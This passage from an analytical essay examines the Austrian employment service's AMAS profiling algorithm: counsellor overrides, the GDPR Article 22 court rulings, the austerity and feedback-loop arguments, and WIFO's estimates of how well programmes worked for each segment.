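The researchers also expected that spending money on the low segment would hurt an office's performance figures. According to Marte-Huainigg, the targets for 2020 would have weakened this disincentive. The targets covered training success only for the medium segment, and they used the computed segment even if a counsellor had changed it. If a counsellor moved a client from low to medium, the client's success or failure in a course would therefore not have counted for or against the office.

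In Allhutter's scenario, an override goes wrong for Schifteh A., an invented client whose score of 22% puts her in the low segment. Because she is a recent migrant, her score comes without explanatory text, so her counsellor can only compare the number with her career. Her education and line of work suggest very good prospects, but the counsellor moves her up only to the medium segment, which makes various courses available to her. She had planned to apply for jobs straight away, but after being rated low and then corrected, she begins to doubt her chances. She accepts a course, which delays her applications.

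The scenario depends on Allhutter's assumption that a counsellor who starts from "low" will hesitate to go all the way to "high". Under the general rule, counsellors could change the segment, and nothing in the AMS's slides or its guide for counsellors limited them to one step. The assumption is plausible, since people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen (anchoring), but the scenario can't show how often this would happen. The scenario also differs from the usual complaint about AMAS, because Schifteh A. ends up with more support than she needs.

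Job seekers had some ways to challenge a result themselves. A counsellor could correct a wrong record, and the next monthly calculation would use the new information. An outdated job offer, for example, could keep someone in the high segment until a counsellor deleted it. Job seekers could also complain to the head of their local office or to the ombudsperson at their provincial AMS branch. The researchers wrote that the documents described no formal process for demanding an explanation after a classification. This is a little unfair to the AMS, since Buchinger's letter mentions internal complaint rules and a plan to include the segment and the reasons for it in the data report that people can request.

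These routes were weak, however. The ombudsperson could mediate and get someone else to look at the case, but job seekers have no legal right to a particular course and could not have their scores deleted.

The ITA report's recommendations address both problems. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' project page, *AMS algorithm*, and TU Wien Informatics, the team called for systems and data to be transparent enough for a full outside evaluation. It also recommended rights of access and objection for the people affected, public consultations, and training for counsellors and clients. Publishing all 96 equations would mostly have helped researchers and oversight bodies. A right to object would have been more useful to someone in Schifteh A.'s position, if the AMS had to give reasons for its response.

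### What the courts decided

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The AMS had planned to make the system compulsory for counsellors on that day. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the authority had two objections. First, the law set out the AMS's tasks but did not expressly allow profiling, which produces new information about a person. Second, the authority considered AMAS a form of automated decision-making, because only internal guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, and in some cases counsellors might rely on the score alone.

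The second objection concerns Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Three conditions must all be met:

- there is a decision about the person;
- it is based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling;
- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

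The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It found a sufficient legal basis in the law governing the AMS and held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human involvement. The authority had argued that counsellors short of time might adopt the scores routinely. The court replied that this concerned whether the AMS enforced its own rules, not whether the system was lawful.

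The data protection authority appealed, and on 21 December 2023 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment (case Ro 2021/04/0010). It agreed that the AMS had a legal basis, even for using health data, but reversed the judgment because of Article 22. Two weeks earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if a bank's choice depends heavily on it, even though the bank formally decides on the loan. After this ruling, the AMS could no longer rely only on the fact that a counsellor formally decided, because it also mattered how much the counsellor's choice depended on the score.

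The Federal Administrative Court then re-examined the case and ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that AMAS was not a prohibited form of automated decision-making because counsellors kept full power to decide and could use additional information to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

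Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the "continued use" of AMAS. This is misleading because the dispute had stopped the AMS from introducing it. The court could therefore judge the role that the AMS had designed for counsellors, but not what they would have done after a year of busy appointments. The researchers' prediction that counsellors would routinely accept the algorithm's results remains untested.

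They had also argued that calling the score a "second opinion" let the AMS escape the GDPR and the Equal Treatment Act, which they believed applied only to fully automated systems. This is wrong about the GDPR as a whole, because AMAS needed a legal basis and had to meet the stricter rules for health data however much counsellors were involved. The researchers were closer to the truth about Article 22, as the AMS won in 2025 on the grounds that counsellors had the power to decide. But the SCHUFA ruling made Article 22 harder to avoid than they had described, because an agency can no longer rely on a human who merely signs off on the score.

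Their claim about the Equal Treatment Act is the weakest. Equal treatment law also covers decisions made by people, and Buchinger had defended AMAS by arguing that any indirect unequal treatment would be permissible.

The courts did not decide whether AMAS discriminated, because they reviewed the ban only under data protection law. A discrimination case would normally need a job seeker whom the AMS had treated worse because of the score. There may be no such person, since AMAS never went into routine use.

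## Was it justified to move support away from those with the lowest chances?

The AMS justified its plan by arguing that expensive programmes did little for people whose chances were already very good or very poor, and that it should spend its money where it would put the most people into work. Allhutter and her co-authors mainly criticised the second claim, and economists later tested the first.

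### Why the AMS wanted a new strategy

Austria's unemployment rate rose from 5.9% in 2008 to 9.1% in 2015, according to Marte-Huainigg's slides, and was still 7.4% in 2019. The long-term jobless made up 14% of the unemployed in 2009 and 35% in 2017, and their share fell only to 33% after two better years. Meanwhile, the AMS's budget stagnated. According to the slides, support was also becoming less effective, some clients kept coming back, and by 2015 the AMS was overstretched despite hiring more staff.

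Bachberger-Strolz (2020), in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, quotes board member Johannes Kopf as saying that the AMS had spent money on costly programmes that achieved little for some people, such as intensive skilled-worker training for those far from the labour market. He said it had also spent money on people who would probably have found work without help, which economists call deadweight.

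The AMS therefore planned to spend less on people in the high segment, concentrate on those in the medium segment and send those in the low segment to BBEN, a cheaper outside counselling service. BBEN would offer them case management and help stabilising their lives, for up to a year in the pilot. One of Marte-Huainigg's slides describes BBEN as compulsory for everyone in the low segment, but according to another, the AMS only has to offer it or something more suitable. The protected target groups, such as people over 50, would be exempt.

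The change might have been smaller than the public debate suggested. Bachberger-Strolz estimated that about 5 to 10% of people with low chances would lose access to two programmes, skilled-worker training and temporary jobs in social enterprises. Counsellors could also move someone to a higher group if they expected the planned support to improve that person's chances. This let them consider what a course would do for a client, which the score doesn't measure.

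The evidence for BBEN was weak. Kopf said it achieved similar results to the social enterprises at roughly a tenth of the cost. Early AMS figures showed 33% of participants in work three months afterwards, but Bachberger-Strolz points out that the AMS could evaluate only about a fifth of the cases. Later figures for unsubsidised work ranged from 5 to 18%. Among people with several disadvantages, 7% had unsubsidised work six months after BBEN, compared with 15% after a job in a social enterprise. These figures don't show what either programme caused, since different people may have taken part. Eppel, Mahringer and Böheim (2020) found in *BBEN* that the 2017–18 pilot saved the AMS nothing within a year, though a year is short for clients with so many problems.

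### The argument about austerity

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* points out that nearly all the model's inputs describe the job seeker, while its weights reflect employers' hiring. The researchers' political argument is that the traits are much easier to see than the weights, so poor chances come to look like a personal failing. They call this the individualisation of unemployment. But any tool for sorting individuals needs data about individuals, and nobody had studied whether AMAS would have changed how counsellors and clients explained unemployment.

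The researchers add that job seekers can do little about most of these traits. They can't change their age or their work history, and they could have avoided care obligations only by not having children. The researchers saw some room for influence in the variable for AMS programmes, because someone who takes a course changes their record. In fact, this makes their case stronger than they realised. All three kinds of programme have negative weights in the published equation, and according to Marte-Huainigg the variable covers only the four years *before* the current case. A course would therefore leave this variable unchanged until the person's next spell of unemployment, and then lower the score. (The weights are probably negative because the AMS had sent people with poorer chances on courses, not because the courses did harm.)

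Education is the main exception, since a new vocational qualification can raise a person's score at the next monthly recalculation. But some people in the low segment would lose access to programmes including skilled-worker training, an obvious way to get such a qualification.

Under the minister's targets for 2019, the AMS was to pay only for training that was actually suitable for getting people into work. The researchers argue that, by this standard, a person with a low score looks like a waste of resources. The AMS's targets for 2020 partly support this argument. They excluded training success and case duration for the low segment, and the AMS suspended a target for the share of low-segment clients receiving support while it built up BBEN. Helping such a client would therefore not have improved an office's results on these measures.

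The researchers conclude from this that AMAS would bring austerity into everyday counselling. The Court of Auditors had wanted the AMS to cope with more job seekers on the same budget. By February 2019 the ministry expected "potential savings regarding personnel and resources". The Institute of Technology Assessment adds, in its summary of the ITA report, that counselling would become more efficient only if counsellors mostly adopted the computed segment routinely.

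The documents show that the government wanted savings, but not that it needed AMAS to make them. That government had also left office by the time the article appeared. An agency with a fixed budget has to refuse some people with or without a score, and abandoning AMAS would not have paid for any extra courses. The more convincing part of the argument is that AMAS would have made a political choice about how to ration support look like a technical result.

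### The feedback loop

The researchers also feared that the model would be trained on poor outcomes it had helped cause. Suppose that 26% of a group reach the long-term target with normal support and 23% without it. After one bad year, the model estimates their chance at 24%, just under the cut-off, and the AMS withdraws their courses. Two years later, 23% have succeeded. The next model is trained on this result and keeps the group in the low segment, although the group would belong in the medium one with support.

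Several things would weaken the loop. Counsellors could overrule the computed segment, and job seekers under 25 and the protected target groups would keep full support. BBEN might also work as well as the courses it replaced. Most importantly, the loop depends on the courses helping people with low scores. If the AMS was right that they hardly did, withdrawing them would do little harm and would barely change the data used to train later models.

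Accurate low forecasts would not mean that AMS support had failed to help. The Ombudsman Board remarked that they would, which seems to back the AMS here, but the model was trained on data from people who had received the usual support, so its forecasts already included any benefit from it. A forecast of 20% could be correct even if courses had raised the figure from 10%.

### Helping the worst placed first

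Allhutter and her co-authors name Australia, Ireland and Sweden as countries that use similar forecasts for the opposite purpose, to find people at high risk of long-term unemployment and give them extra support early. In *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (2025), Eppel, Huemer and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) call Austria's planned focus on the medium group unique internationally. Bachberger-Strolz says the United States has the same focus, but this fits poorly with the American scheme she describes, which gives priority to people with the longest expected unemployment.

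The comparison weakens part of the researchers' own argument. An agency that wants to prioritise people with the worst chances needs a way to find them, and an early-warning system also scores people by traits they mostly can't change. Bachberger-Strolz makes a related point against critics of AMAS, that measuring people's chances doesn't by itself lead to discriminatory use of the results. She still wanted the AMS to abandon the system, objecting that a forecast of someone's chances doesn't show which programme would help them.

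She also explains why agencies disagree about whom to put first. They can aim to produce the largest total benefit or to help the neediest, and these aims lead to the same choice only if programmes work best for people with the poorest chances. In Kentucky, researchers found no relation between the expected length of unemployment and the effect of employment services on earnings. Putting the neediest first was therefore no more efficient there, though it could still be fairer.

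### WIFO's test of the plan

WIFO examined whether programmes worked less well for people in the low segment. It first published the results in German, in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022). The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation commissioned the study, so it shares a client with the ITA report. The 2025 working paper gives the method and figures in English.

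The economists used records of people aged 20 to 59 who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before AMAS could influence who got which programme. They had no access to the AMS's own scores, so they rebuilt the model and applied it to these years. To get segments of about the right size, they lowered the cut-off for the high segment from 66% to 55% and raised the one for the low segment from 25% to 30%. On average, this put 28% of the unemployed in the low segment, 59% in the medium one and 13% in the high one.

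(Their description of AMAS differs from the 2018 concept paper. They say that the AMS took each probability directly from the success rate of past clients with the same characteristics, and merged groups that were too small by dropping characteristics. If so, the final system did more than add up separate disadvantages, at least for common combinations.)

The economists then compared participants with "statistical twins". For each person who entered a programme in a given month, they looked for up to four people who had been unemployed for about as long, had a similar probability of entering it, and did not start a programme that month. They estimated that probability from age, health, education, 15 years of work history, the local labour market and many other factors. The estimated effect is the difference in later employment between the two groups. For training alone, the data contained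 15.6 million monthly observations, including 376,551 entries into a course.

The table shows the share of people in unsubsidised work three years after entry, first for participants and then for their twins.

| Programme | Medium segment | Effect (points) | Low segment | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by outside providers | 50.5% v. 46.0% | +4.5 | 23.8% v. 21.5% | +2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 53.9% v. 48.3% | +5.7 | 27.6% v. 21.1% | +6.5 |
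| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit organisations | 43.1% v. 38.7% | +4.4 | 24.0% v. 18.4% | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | 66.1% v. 47.8% | +18.3 | 49.0% v. 25.1% | +23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found unsubsidised jobs | 66.1% v. 65.2% | +1.0 | 49.0% v. 49.0% | 0.0 |

Wage subsidies have two rows because some employers would have hired the person without the subsidy. The first row assumes that none would have, and the second that all would have. An earlier WIFO study put the share at about half, which would make the effect roughly 10 points in the medium segment and 12 in the low one.

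These results contradict the general claim that expensive programmes do little for people with poor chances. In the 2022 study, temporary jobs helped people in the low segment at least as much as those in the medium segment. The study suggests that the AMS may have gone wrong by judging programmes on how many participants had work afterwards. After a temporary job, 24% of people in the low segment had unsubsidised work, compared with 43% in the medium segment, but the low segment would also have had a lower rate without the temporary job.

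WIFO's summary is a little too hard on the AMS, however. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain why temporary jobs and course subsidies appeared to help the low segment more. The other two differences are large. Wage subsidies did more for the low segment, while training by outside providers did more for the medium segment and had more participants than the other three programmes together.

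The economists note that the training effect is slightly larger in the low segment in percentage terms (10.8% against 9.9%). Percentage points matter more for an agency that wants to get as many people as possible into work. Moving 1,000 training places from the low to the medium segment would mean about 22 more people in work three years later. If half the subsidised jobs would have existed anyway, moving 1,000 wage subsidies the same way would mean about 23 fewer people in work. The AMS could have moved only the training places, although almost three quarters of trainees already came from the medium segment.

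If counsellors sent only the most motivated people in the low segment on courses, and the records don't capture motivation, the estimated effects for that group are too high. The working paper also compares effects but not costs, and it doesn't test the four programmes against BBEN. If BBEN worked nearly as well at a much lower cost, the AMS's plan could still have saved money.

WIFO's main conclusion stayed the same across the three versions, but its wording changed. The 2022 study said the shift would probably not bring the hoped-for gains, and that both employment programmes clearly worked better in the low segment. The 2025 paper repeated this and allowed for some gains from reallocating external training. The abstract of the later version, *Algorithmic Profiling*, says only that there is "no systematic evidence" of weaker effects in the low segment, which fits the figures better. It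 still recommends giving priority to the most disadvantaged. Equal effects alone don't justify that priority, because an agency interested only in efficiency would have no reason to prefer either group.

All three versions criticise the division into three segments as too crude. The 2022 study suggests that education and health may be better indicators of who benefits from a programme than the segment is. An agency could instead estimate the effect of each programme on each person. Bachberger-Strolz describes a Swiss simulation in which this raised the share of people in work a year after a programme from 50% to 58%, with programme budgets unchanged. When Swiss offices tried it, only about a third of counsellors used the estimates at all.

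### Efficiency and justice

WIFO's results support the researchers' doubts about the plan's efficiency. They also support the first step in the feedback loop, because people in the low segment did benefit from programmes that the AMS wanted to restrict. But the loop might have been weak. If a third of a group had lost outside training that raised each person's chance of success by 2.3 points, the group's success rate would have fallen by less than one point. Losing wage subsidies could have lowered it by about four points.

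Such estimates can't test the arguments about individualisation and justice, because they measure the effects of programmes, not how a score changes people's view of unemployment or whether a distribution of support is fair. WIFO judged the plan by the AMS's own standard, the number of people in work, which the researchers rejected. The disagreement is clearest for outside training, where moving places to the medium segment would probably have put more people into work and so would be justified by the AMS's standard. The researchers believed that support should go first to the groups most disadvantaged in the labour market. On that view, the estimated 22 extra people in work would not justify taking 1,000 places from people with the lowest chances.
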